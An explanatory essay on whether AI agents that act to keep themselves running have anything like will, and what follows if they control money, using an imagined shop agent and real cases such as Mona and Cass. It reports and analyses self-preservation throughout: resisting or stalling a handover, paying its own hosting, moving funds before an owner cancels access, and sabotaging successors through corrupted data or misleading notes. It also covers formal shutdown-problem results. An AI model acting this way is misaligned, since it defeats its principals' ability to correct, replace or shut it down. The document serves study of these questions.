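# Self-Preserving AI Systems: Whether Their Behaviour Amounts to Will, and What Follows if They Control Assets

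## What the question asks

Self-preservation in an AI system is behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the system's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted it in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, both on theoretical grounds, when nobody had a system to test the prediction on. Researchers now provoke this behaviour in tests of commercial models. It raises the philosophical question of whether a system that acts to keep itself running has anything that deserves to be called will, and the economic question of what happens if such a system controls money and other assets.

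Suppose the owner of a small shop puts software in charge of it, with a $20,000 budget, a bank account, and the power to order stock, pay bills and hire staff. One Friday the owner tells the software that a newer model will take over on Monday, and asks it to write handover notes and pass on the passwords. The software may do so. It may also reply that the change is a mistake, put off the notes week after week, or use the account to pay a hosting company for a year of its own running costs.

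This shop is invented, but real ones resemble it. In April 2026 the AI safety startup Andon Labs gave a system it calls Mona $21,000 and a café in Stockholm to run, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis tried something close to the Friday message with a system named Cass, according to the trade-press article *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026). They gave Cass email, social media and a payment card, and it set up an online shop for novelty mugs. The team then told Cass that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor, pitched the Science Museum in London and sent out many posts, but sold nothing.

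Mona, Cass and the software in the imaginary shop are AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions through tools over many steps. Most current agents run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for, in this case the shop's owner. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for the goal's own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps to achieve something else. If the shop agent's final goal is profit, cheap stock, reliable staff and a good location are instrumental goals.

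A system is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. The shop agent may not be conscious, but every definition in the last paragraph would apply to it either way.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents, also defines self-preservation by behaviour, whatever the agent's reason for it, and makes no claim about intent. It excludes some conduct that looks similar. An agent is not preserving itself in this sense if it first checks the facts, tries a legitimate smaller fix before the drastic one, refuses to take part in the scenario at all, or does the whole job badly. So if the shop agent telephones the owner to ask whether the Friday message is genuine, that does not count, though it probably would if the agent did so every Friday for a year.

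### Three sources of self-preservation

An agent can come to favour its own continuity because someone gave it survival as an objective. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, defines such an agent as one that picks the course of action with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ · aliveₜ

Here aliveₜ is 1 if the agent is still running at step t and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all future steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step counts relative to the present one, so an agent with a γ close to 1 is patient. The formula has no term for mugs, coffee or customers. Existing projects are designed to come close to this objective. COAI Research's *Position* describes the open-source agent Automaton, which has the tagline "If it cannot pay, it stops existing" and is advertised by its builders as an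 AI that earns its own existence.

An agent may also preserve itself as a means to some other objective. In Altman's second definition, the agent maximises Σ γᵗ · rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t, such as the week's profit. The sum doesn't include a reward for staying switched on, but an agent that is switched off can't act to increase later profits. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that this gives agents with a very wide range of final goals an instrumental reason to survive. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) stresses that this doesn't require any feeling.

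The remaining source, selection, works on populations. Variants that last longer or copy themselves more become a larger share of the population, even if no agent has a goal concerning survival. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes what may be an early example, Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024. Its agents hold their own digital wallets, issue crypto tokens to pay for their computing, and breed successor agents, and only some of their lines survive.

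These three sources can produce the same behaviour for a long time, but the behaviour differs when survival conflicts with the assigned task. Suppose the old shop agent makes $100 a week, the newer model would make $130, and the old agent has both figures. An agent with survival as its objective still resists the handover, because the extra $30 does not serve that objective. An agent whose final goal is the shop's profit writes the notes and passes on the passwords, because being replaced is now the best way to achieve its goal.

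Selection for persistence need not produce agents that try to preserve themselves, because an agent shaped by selection does whatever helped its predecessors last. If they lasted because they renewed their hosting contracts early, the agent renews its own early, whether or not it needs to. But owners may instead have kept and copied the agents that gave them no trouble. In that case, the agent hands over control without resisting, and this compliance helps its line spread.

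The prediction about the profit-seeking agent depends on how its goal is worded. An agent whose goal is "the shop's profit" has a reason to step aside, but one whose goal is "the profit that I make for the shop" has almost as strong a reason to stay as if someone had told it to survive. A principal who types the instruction in a hurry may not notice the difference.

The sources of self-preserving behaviour can also combine. Bostrom notes that humans often seem to value survival for its own sake. The usual explanation is that selection produced this value, and it might do the same in a population of AI agents.

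When survival and the assigned task call for the same actions, an agent's behaviour reveals little about its motive. A sale would have completed Cass's assignment and also kept Cass switched on, so its burst of activity fits either motive. In another episode, an instruction conflicted with the continuity of Cass's memory. The team had told Cass to share nothing sensitive with a certain George, who was in fact Fry using a different phone number. George then said that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it. Human Resources Director reports that Cass handed over its passwords and posted them on a public website. Cass may have disobeyed to preserve its memory, but gullibility is at least as good an explanation, since an agent that gives in to any sufficiently urgent story would have done the same. Telling such explanations apart takes many trials in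 which only one thing changes at a time.

### What it is that continues

So far "keeps itself running" has passed as if it were clear what "itself" refers to. A person's body, memories and aims normally travel together. With an AI agent, at least five things can continue or end separately:

- the running process, that is, the program now executing on some server;
- the weights, the numbers that training has fixed and that determine how the model responds to what it reads;
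- the memory, which for the shop agent means its ledger, its notes and its past messages;
- the goals;
- the line of copies, meaning other copies of the agent and the versions that descend from it.

Suppose that on Monday the owner stops the process and deletes the old weights, but passes the ledger, the notes and the instruction to make a profit to the newer model. Has the agent survived? Its memory and goal more or less have, but its process and weights have not. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) adds that a change of model leaves most of an agent's memories in place but can alter how the agent uses them. For example, the newer model may draw different conclusions from the old model's notes.

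Conversely, Mona's café stayed open and Mona kept running it, but old orders dropped out of Mona's context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at once. According to an Andon Labs staff member quoted by Landymore, Mona then completely forgot what it had ordered. The staff member suspected that this was why a café with a handful of employees came to own 3,000 rubber gloves.

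Preserving one of these things can mean giving up another. For example, the owner might let the shop agent keep its process and weights if it follows a new instruction to ignore profit and sell everything at cost. The alternative is to be deleted and replaced by the newer model, which would continue to pursue profit. The agent would accept the new instruction if it were protecting its weights, but would choose deletion if it were protecting its goal. Bostrom argues that the goal may well matter more for software, because a program that can copy itself and move between machines has little reason to care about any particular body, but its present goals are more likely to be achieved if something still pursues them later.

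What an agent protects may also depend on what its makers have taught it to identify as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five language models on plain statements of identity that contained no preferences or value judgments. One example was that the model is its weight file and ends when no copy of that file exists. They then asked the models whether they approved of a proposal to shut down the present deployment, delete its weights and give its work to a substitute. Models that had learned to identify with their weights approved 74% of the time when the substitute was an identical copy and 18% of the time when it was an unrelated model. Before this training, the same models had approved 47% and 58% of the time. The questions were hypothetical and multiple-choice, and no model could act on its answers. The results still suggest that the question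 "would it resist shutdown?" is incomplete unless it specifies what the shutdown would end.

Copying causes a further difficulty once the shop agent has a bank account. If its memory exists on two servers, both copies will give the same answers about who they are, and both will have the password. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem of authority, in which two copies may be alike in every respect but only the one authorised to continue counts as the successor. People would have to make and enforce that rule. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that the law currently has no easy way to do this, because an AI's goals are not reliably tied to any one machine, model or running instance.

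### The chain of claims

The worry that self-preserving AI systems might come to matter economically rests on six claims.

1. *AI agents favour their own continuity.* They act so as to stay in operation, and they do so often enough to matter outside staged tests.
2. *The behaviour is goal-directed.* A system is outcome-directed if it reliably brings about some outcome, whatever happens inside it. A simple computer worm reliably ends up on more machines, though nothing in its code need stand for that result. A goal-directed system represents the outcome internally and selects its actions because of that representation.
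3. *It deserves the name will.* One candidate is functional will, the lasting, flexible and self-regulated pursuit of goals, described without reference to experience. Whether will in the full sense also requires consciousness is in dispute.
4. *The agent gains control of resources.* Control of an asset is the practical power to spend or direct it. Legal ownership is a different thing and requires legal personhood, the capacity in law to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
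5. *The agent holds those resources over long periods.* It keeps and reinvests them, perhaps for longer than a human owner would.
6. *The economy changes.* Agents come to hold a share of wealth large enough to affect who owns what, or what firms produce and for whom.

The claims in this list do not each depend on the one before, so refuting the third would not refute the last three. An agent may move money without having a will, as payroll software does every month. In Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, Luna, an agent at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, lists a bank account among the tools it controls. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna also hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs is their legal employer. Luna therefore has a good deal of practical control but no legal standing, and neither fact settles whether it has a will. Holding assets for a long time does not require a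 will either, since an owner could instruct an agent to reinvest for fifty years. A large number of short-lived agents could also change an economy even if none of them held assets for long.

The earlier claims can also hold while the later ones fail. Cass made no money, whatever the reason for its behaviour. By May 2026, Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its budget and made $5,700 in sales. Neither is close to being self-funding, which means earning enough revenue to cover its own running costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) makes this the condition for an agent to continue without a human sponsor.

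Arbel and colleagues rely on the same independence when they argue that the law should act on AI agents directly, with fines and confiscation as well as permissions. Their argument requires agents to make decisions in pursuit of goals, but they state that it does not require consciousness.

The first claim bears on the fourth in one respect. Payroll software stops paying when the shop's owner cancels the payment card, but an agent that favours its own continuity and sees the cancellation coming has a reason to move the balance elsewhere first.

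## Why an agent with a goal has reason to keep running

An agent that moves the shop's money before the owner can cancel its card may only be protecting the profit the owner told it to make. This would fit a pattern that Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom describe, in which agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, including survival, resources and the protection of their final goals against change. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence.

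Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play once it is unplugged, so any action that lets someone unplug it scores very low by the robot's own standard. Omohundro concludes that the robot will try to stop people from unplugging it, unless its designers take great care.

### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

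1. The agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. If the agent is still running later, it will be able to do things that make the goal more likely to be achieved.
3. So the agent's survival is useful to its goal.
4. The agent is good enough at reasoning about means and ends to notice this and act on it.
5. All of this holds for a wide range of final goals and situations.
6. So many agents are likely to try to stay in operation, whatever their final goals are.

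The first two premises have exceptions. An agent whose only goal is to win its current game of chess has nothing left to achieve once the game ends, and an agent that wants a letter to arrive can do nothing more to help after posting it. Bostrom accepts such limits and claims only that the premises hold under a fairly wide range of conditions.

Omohundro supports the fourth premise with an argument from economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep paying to travel in a circle, and others can profit by selling it the tickets. Because competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, an agent able to inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove them. An agent that removed them all would behave as if it assigned each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. Bostrom compares survival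 for such an agent to filing a tax return, which most people do for the sake of their other goals without having any drive to do it.

The fifth premise rests partly on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. If that is right, nobody can assume that a very capable system will have goals that make it indifferent to being switched off.

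The weakest step is the last one, from "useful" to "likely to try". Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, yet he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he would have to give up too much and would probably fail. The same can be true of survival. Suppose the shop agent would earn the shop an extra $3,000 by staying, but an attempt to block Monday's handover has a 10% chance of success and would cost the shop $500 in locked accounts and lost trade if it failed. The attempt is worth 0.1 × $3,000 − 0.9 × $500, or −$150, so the agent has no reason to make the attempt even though surviving would be useful to its goal.

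The usual reply is that a highly capable agent would give up little by making the attempt. Gallow answers that what counts as giving something up depends on what the agent wants, so this reply relies on a guess about the agent's desires. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) offer a better reply in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their mathematical model, an agent acts in several separate regions of a universe and can use the resources it gains in one region in the others. They prove that if a plan in some region returns whatever resources it uses, and the agent doesn't care what happens in that region, then adding the plan never makes the agent worse off. They infer that the agent will take the resources unless its goals give it a specific reason not to. This supports Bostrom's conclusion where the agent gives up nothing or nearly nothing to survive, as might be true of a program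 that can copy itself to a second server unnoticed, but it doesn't cover the agent with the locked accounts.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the case for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that neither of the leading accounts supports the alarming conclusions (cited in Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). If promoting a goal means making it more likely, then whether survival promotes a goal depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the shop example, the old agent's survival promotes profit compared with an empty shop, but not compared with a shop that the newer model runs.

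Thorstad challenges the stronger claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. His main objection to the informal argument is that an agent may have many final goals at once. Survival may serve one of them, such as profit, and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. We can't infer that an agent will pursue survival just because it serves one goal, without knowing the agent's other goals and how it weighs them. A catastrophe would also defeat many goals, so an agent that ordinarily has a reason to keep running may lose that reason in the case Thorstad is discussing.

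Bostrom's defenders mostly accept their critics' logic but dispute which goals AI systems could end up with. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, grants that a smarter-than-human AI could in principle care deeply about people, but says that current methods of building AI can produce an enormous variety of goals that researchers can hardly predict or shape. The disagreement is therefore largely about which goals training produces, and neither side can settle it by reasoning about goals in general.

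### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaces the vague phrase "a wide range of final goals" with something countable. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard kind of model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number.

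A small case shows how the result works. An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The right door lets it move to any one of k other states and stay there for good. Each of the k + 1 final states has a reward drawn independently at random from the same distribution, with no ties. The agent is patient enough to care only about the state it ends up in.

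Each of the k + 1 states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown therefore comes out best with probability 1/(k + 1), and going right is best with probability

k/(k + 1)

With three states behind the right door, staying on is best 75% of the time, and with nine it is best 90% of the time. The agent has no preference for survival itself, and the reward for shutdown is drawn in the same way as the reward for any other state. Another state usually has a higher reward because shutdown is only one state and there are several others.

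Turner and colleagues don't need the random draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to shutdown and three other states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to a state other than shutdown. Their theorems extend this counting to much larger environments, including the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour not running straight into a ghost, even when they are unrelated to the game's normal score. They also define power, roughly, as the best result an agent can get from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

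An agent's reason to keep running depends heavily on how much it values later rewards. An agent with a discount factor of 0 looks only one step ahead. If it chooses between two doors, and each leads first to a single state with its own random reward, it is as likely to go left as right, however many states lie further on.

We can infer little about a trained system such as the shop agent from these theorems alone. They describe agents that choose perfectly in a finite world, and Turner and colleagues note that learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complicated environments. More importantly, the makers of a commercial model try to give it goals they approve of, rather than picking goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to find reward functions without bad incentives.

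Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried in 2023 to extend the result to trained agents. As Thorstad presents their argument, they assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that would have led it to perform perfectly in training. In a situation that training never covered, most of those functions again favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that a person who has learned not to steal won't take an albino snake that someone has left unattended, even if they have never seen one before and could use it to frighten children. Current models likewise apply what they have learned to new cases, imperfectly but far better than the equal-odds assumption allows. This seems right, so the fraction k/(k + 1) shouldn't be read as a forecast for any real system.

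Gallow's own calculations support the same conclusion from different assumptions. He draws an agent's desires at random over whole ways the world could turn out, including those in which the agent no longer exists. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, but he does find biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The last bias is close to the reason staying on has an advantage in the two-door example. If only one state lies behind the right door, k is 1 and the formula gives 50%, so staying on has no advantage. On this reasoning, an agent gains nothing by surviving in a locked account with nothing left to decide.

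### An agent that is unsure what its principal wants

The argument so far assumes that the agent knows its own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an agent can have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone if its goal is to give a human what the human wants and it isn't sure what that is.

In their game a robot has an action in mind and three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The options are worth:

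- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a rational human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting does best because a rational human presses the switch only when the action would do harm. Its margin of 4 over acting at once is the expected loss the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could do either good or harm.

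If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, but the human wrongly stops it 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and disabling the switch is worth 10. The robot then has a reason to disable the switch because its goal is to do what is best for the human.

Most real cases lie between these two. If the human makes mistakes in both directions at the same rate, a robot that leans towards acting should wait for the human if its confidence in the action is lower than the human's accuracy. A robot with 60% confidence should wait for anyone who is right more than 60% of the time. If the robot has 95% confidence and the human is right 90% of the time, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5, so it should act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

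A designer can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, since a robot with no idea what people want is useless to them. Later work relaxes the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and any pattern of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model humans with limited rationality and again find that the AI leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the human and the AI each know things the other doesn't, giving either of them more information can make the AI wait for the human's decision less often.

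Two limits matter more than these refinements. The first is that, in the original game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from whether the human presses the switch. If it had other sources, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. The second is that the robot shares the human's goal from the outset. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, observes that the game amounts to saying that there is no control problem where there is no conflict of interest. An agent that knows its final goal is to make paperclips learns nothing useful from seeing a human reach for the switch.

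### Thornley's theorem

What if the agent's goals are its own, and it can influence whether someone presses the switch? The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about this case in *The shutdown problem* (2024). As Thorstad restates it, the agent may leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
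- Its preferences don't run in circles.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome that it likes better.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose at the next step and working backwards from there.
- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to bring one about if it has the opposite preference. Suppose the future is worth 8 to the agent if it stays on and 3 if it doesn't, and the chance of a press is 50% if the agent does nothing and 10% if it interferes. Doing nothing is then worth 5.5 and interfering is worth 7.5. With values of 8 and 7.9 the agent would still interfere, because under the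 last assumption it loses nothing by interfering.

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out requests to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's unconditional preference differs from its preference conditional on the command. An agent may likewise prefer to stay on, other things being equal, but prefer to shut down once someone has asked it to.

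A request could make this difference in two ways. First, if the people in charge urgently want the agent off, its plans may be about to do serious damage, so the agent should treat the request as evidence and lower its estimate of what staying on is worth. The off-switch game uses this reasoning. Second, the request makes blocking the button an act of disobedience, which matters to an agent that cares about people's wishes. Such an agent breaks the sixth assumption. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly includes the instruction in its mathematical model, by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human whose preferences it doesn't fully know.

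Both of Thorstad's routes work only for agents that already give weight to human judgement or wishes. Thornley doubts that developers can count on this. By Thorstad's account, Thornley argues that it would be hard to make agents that always do what people want, and hard to train them specifically not to tamper with shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that an agent can disobey in small things without being willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is a fair point against the catastrophic conclusion, but it is less reassuring for the shop's owner, because even small acts of disobedience with a bank account would be bad enough.

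The theorem applies only to agents that have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed, so training agents without that preference may be a way to avoid resistance to shutdown. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) have trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives, but to do as well as possible in whatever length of life they get. Thorstad describes one of the simple grid games they used. The game lasts two moves, but pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both of the available coins. An agent trained to have no preference chooses at random between the short game and the long one, and would still do so if the long game were worth a hundred coins and the short game only one. Thorstad regards this as a large sacrifice for safety. Whether it is too large depends on how likely agents would be to resist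 shutdown without this training.

### Refusing to build a stronger successor

Concern for its goals can make an agent resist shutdown, but it can also discourage the agent from improving itself or building something more powerful, the steps a system often repeats in stories of runaway AI. A more powerful system with different goals is a danger to the agent that builds it, much as it is to people.

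Gans, an economist, made this argument with a model of an economy in which the strong can take what the weak have. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips starts with no strength. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain strength it must switch on one with that goal. Once running, this specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maker and would keep every resource. The paperclip maker would then make no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist switched off. It does switch on AIs that research better ways to make paperclips, because they can't seize anything from it. In this model the paperclip maker gets its materials by trade, and its existence leaves people no worse off.

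The result depends on the assumption that self-improvement means creating another agent. Gans says the danger would return if an AI could upgrade itself and commit the upgraded version to its original goals, and that he cannot determine in his paper whether this is possible.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the problem arises even when an AI rewrites itself. Training may give a system goals that were only correlated with reward. An AI rewarded for making paperclips, for example, might come to value bending metal. If it trained a better version of itself on the same rewards, the new version might discover that casting is faster and come to value that instead. The new version would make more paperclips, but by the first AI's standard it would be a failure that used up all the metal. Even an exact copy would be a competitor if the AI's goal were "the metal that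 I bend", because each copy would value only its own bending.

According to Salib, whether an AI holds back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to make the improved system share its goals. He thinks seeing the risk is the easiest of these and passing on its goals the hardest. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". That qualification matters a great deal, because a model that helps train its successor on a company's instructions is not evidence for or against the prediction.

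The restraint also lasts only until an AI can make a stronger system that reliably shares its goals, at which point it has every reason to make one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to want better versions of itself under this same condition, so they and Salib differ less about the motive than about how long it would take an AI to meet the condition.

An AI that refrains from building better models may still work against people who try to build them. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive, which gives an AI a further reason both to avoid doing such research and to hinder human research. It might corrupt data or add bugs to code. In the shop, an agent that would never train a rival might, for the same reason, write misleading handover notes for a rival that the owner has bought.

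### Survival as a means and as an end

When survival is an instrumental goal, the reason to keep running is only as strong as the difference that the agent makes. For any period, it comes to

(how far the goal advances with the agent) − (how far it advances without the agent) − (the cost of running the agent)

Once the task is finished, continuing to run does nothing more for the agent's goal, and only the cost is left. A more capable successor with the same goal would serve that goal better than the agent could by continuing, which is why the profit-seeking shop agent hands over to the newer model. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the extreme case, in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself so that the other can proceed. A successor with a different goal would do little for the agent's goal or even work against it, which is why the AIs that Gans and Salib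 describe are so wary of one.

However, an agent may have reason to keep running even after it finishes its task, to check that it succeeded. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely sure that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Even if it is 99.9% sure, another check still has some value, and so does the one after that. The agent could go on checking indefinitely unless it bears its own running costs and counts them against its goal, in which case it will stop when the next check is worth less than the electricity it uses.

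An agent whose final goal is survival has no such stopping point. Each further step it runs adds to Altman's sum, even if its work is finished or a better successor is available.

An agent could also shift from valuing survival as a means to valuing it as an end without anyone intending it. Salib describes an AI that researchers trained to open chests in a virtual environment where keys were scarce. They rewarded it only for opening chests, but when they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key, including those that could no longer open anything. Training had turned keys from a means into something like an end. Staying switched on is a means to nearly every task on which developers train an agent, so training might in principle do the same with survival, and the change would not show until the agent had finished its task.

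## Whether pursuing goals without consciousness amounts to will

Suppose training has made survival an end in itself for the shop agent. The agent now puts off the handover notes even though it knows the newer model would earn the shop more. A visitor might say that the agent has a will to survive. Whether the visitor is right depends on how the agent works and on what "will" means, and philosophers have used the word for very different things.

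### Three meanings of will

Arthur Schopenhauer gave the word "will" its widest meaning. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he described will as a blind striving that runs through all of nature and needs no knowledge of what it strives for. A plant that grows towards the light has will in this sense, and so does a falling stone. A program that copies itself from server to server would qualify, but so would the servers, so this definition doesn't distinguish the program from anything else. His argument also gives less support to the idea of machine will than it first seems to, because he began with our inner experience of moving our own bodies and extended it to everything else by analogy.

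The philosopher Michael Bratman sets a stricter standard. He holds that an intention is more than a desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it. Someone who intends to visit Rome in May books a flight, turns down other invitations for that week and doesn't reconsider the trip every morning. Bratman later added "self-governing policies". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that these specify which of its desires an agent will treat as reasons when it deliberates, and that they help to hold the agent's identity together over time. The shop agent would have something like this if it adopted a policy of giving its own continued employment no weight, and still followed the policy when the Friday message arrived.

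Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because they care about which of their desires move them. He gave the example of an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. The craving is a first-order desire because its object is the drug, while the wish not to act on it is a second-order desire because its object is another desire. The equivalent in the shop agent would be an inclination to stall and a wish not to act on it.

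A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. An agent could follow a ten-year investment plan without any attitude to its own motives, while Frankfurt's addict has such an attitude but may be unable to keep to any plan. Functional will, which has to be lasting as well as flexible, is closest to Bratman's idea. Neither Bratman nor Frankfurt mentions experience in his account, although both were writing about people.

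### When a system has a goal

Bratman and Frankfurt start with a creature that already has desires, so they don't help us decide whether a machine has any. Daniel Dennett offered a test based on prediction. We could try to predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the current through its circuits, but it is much quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and will make a sensible move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes his view that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system.

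Many people find this view too generous because it seems to make the goal depend on the observer. Realists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, ascribe a goal only to a system with the right internal states. As a compromise, List suggests treating a successful explanation as evidence that the system has the goal. He compares such an explanation to a driving licence, which is good evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

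Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, distinguishes outcome-directedness, which behaviour alone can show, from goal-directedness, which also depends on internal representations. Suppose two shop agents both pay their hosting bill on the first of every month. The first follows a rule to pay on that date. The second represents staying online as an outcome and has worked out that paying keeps it online. If the hosting company makes its service free, the first agent keeps trying to pay and the second stops.

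Shea adds that an agent's goals must be coherent, a condition realists tend to leave out. A party guest who wants both to empty the buffet and to keep the respect of friends needs a fairly stable way of trading one off against the other, because switching back and forth achieves neither. Dennett's test already requires this coherence, since no set of goals would predict such erratic behaviour well. Internal representations don't guarantee it, because a system could represent two goals perfectly and still keep undoing its own progress. So even if researchers found a representation of survival inside the shop agent, they would still need to know how the agent weighed survival against profit and whether it did so consistently.

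### Dimensions of agency and functional free will

Goals are only part of what people have in mind when they call something an agent. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, distinguishes five dimensions on which systems can differ:

- Goal-directedness. At the minimal level, a system keeps returning to certain states despite disturbances, as bacteria do, which is close to Shea's outcome-directedness. At the higher level, it represents how valuable each outcome is and which actions lead to it, and combines the two to choose.
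- Autonomy. A minimally autonomous system starts acting without anyone prompting it. A highly autonomous one also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.
- Efficacy. This is the power to affect the world without a human in between. A shop agent with a payment card has more of it than a chatbot whose user has to place the orders.
- Planning. A system scores higher the further ahead it can plan, provided that it has learned which steps are useful for later ones.
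- Intentionality. This is the ability to act for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on one's reasons and then endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether there are other ways to qualify.

These dimensions give a profile rather than a total. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has little efficacy but scores high on the other four. Dung deliberately leaves consciousness out of the definitions because it is so hard to investigate that including it would make agency equally hard to establish. That is a good reason for a researcher to define agency this way, but it doesn't show that a system could score high on all five dimensions without being conscious, which Dung treats as an open question.

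The Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela goes further and argues that some language-model agents have free will. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* reports that his examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. His argument has three steps.

1. A system has functional free will if we can't understand and predict its behaviour without assuming that it has goals, faces real alternatives and acts on its intentions.
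2. The only workable explanation of what Voyager and Spitenik do assumes all of these.
3. So they have functional free will.

Martela adds that this doesn't make them conscious, and that free will isn't sufficient for moral responsibility.

The conditions in the first step come from List, who defends each of them. List argues that a computer program can have real alternatives, even though its exact state and inputs determine what it does next, because what is possible depends on the level of description. A description of the shop agent by its beliefs and goals (it knows that milk is low, it has $500 and it wants to avoid waste) fits a huge number of exact machine states. Some of those states lead to an order of 20 litres and others to 30, so both orders are possible for the agent as described. Economists describe human shoppers at the same level when they say that a shopper could have bought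 something else.

For control, List requires two conditional statements to be true. In the case of the stalled notes, the first is that the agent would have written them if it hadn't intended to stay. The second is that it would also have stalled in similar circumstances if it had the same intention. Researchers can test both by experiment. List sets out criteria and doesn't claim that current systems meet them. He also objects to the label "functional free will" because he thinks it wrongly suggests an inferior version of the real thing.

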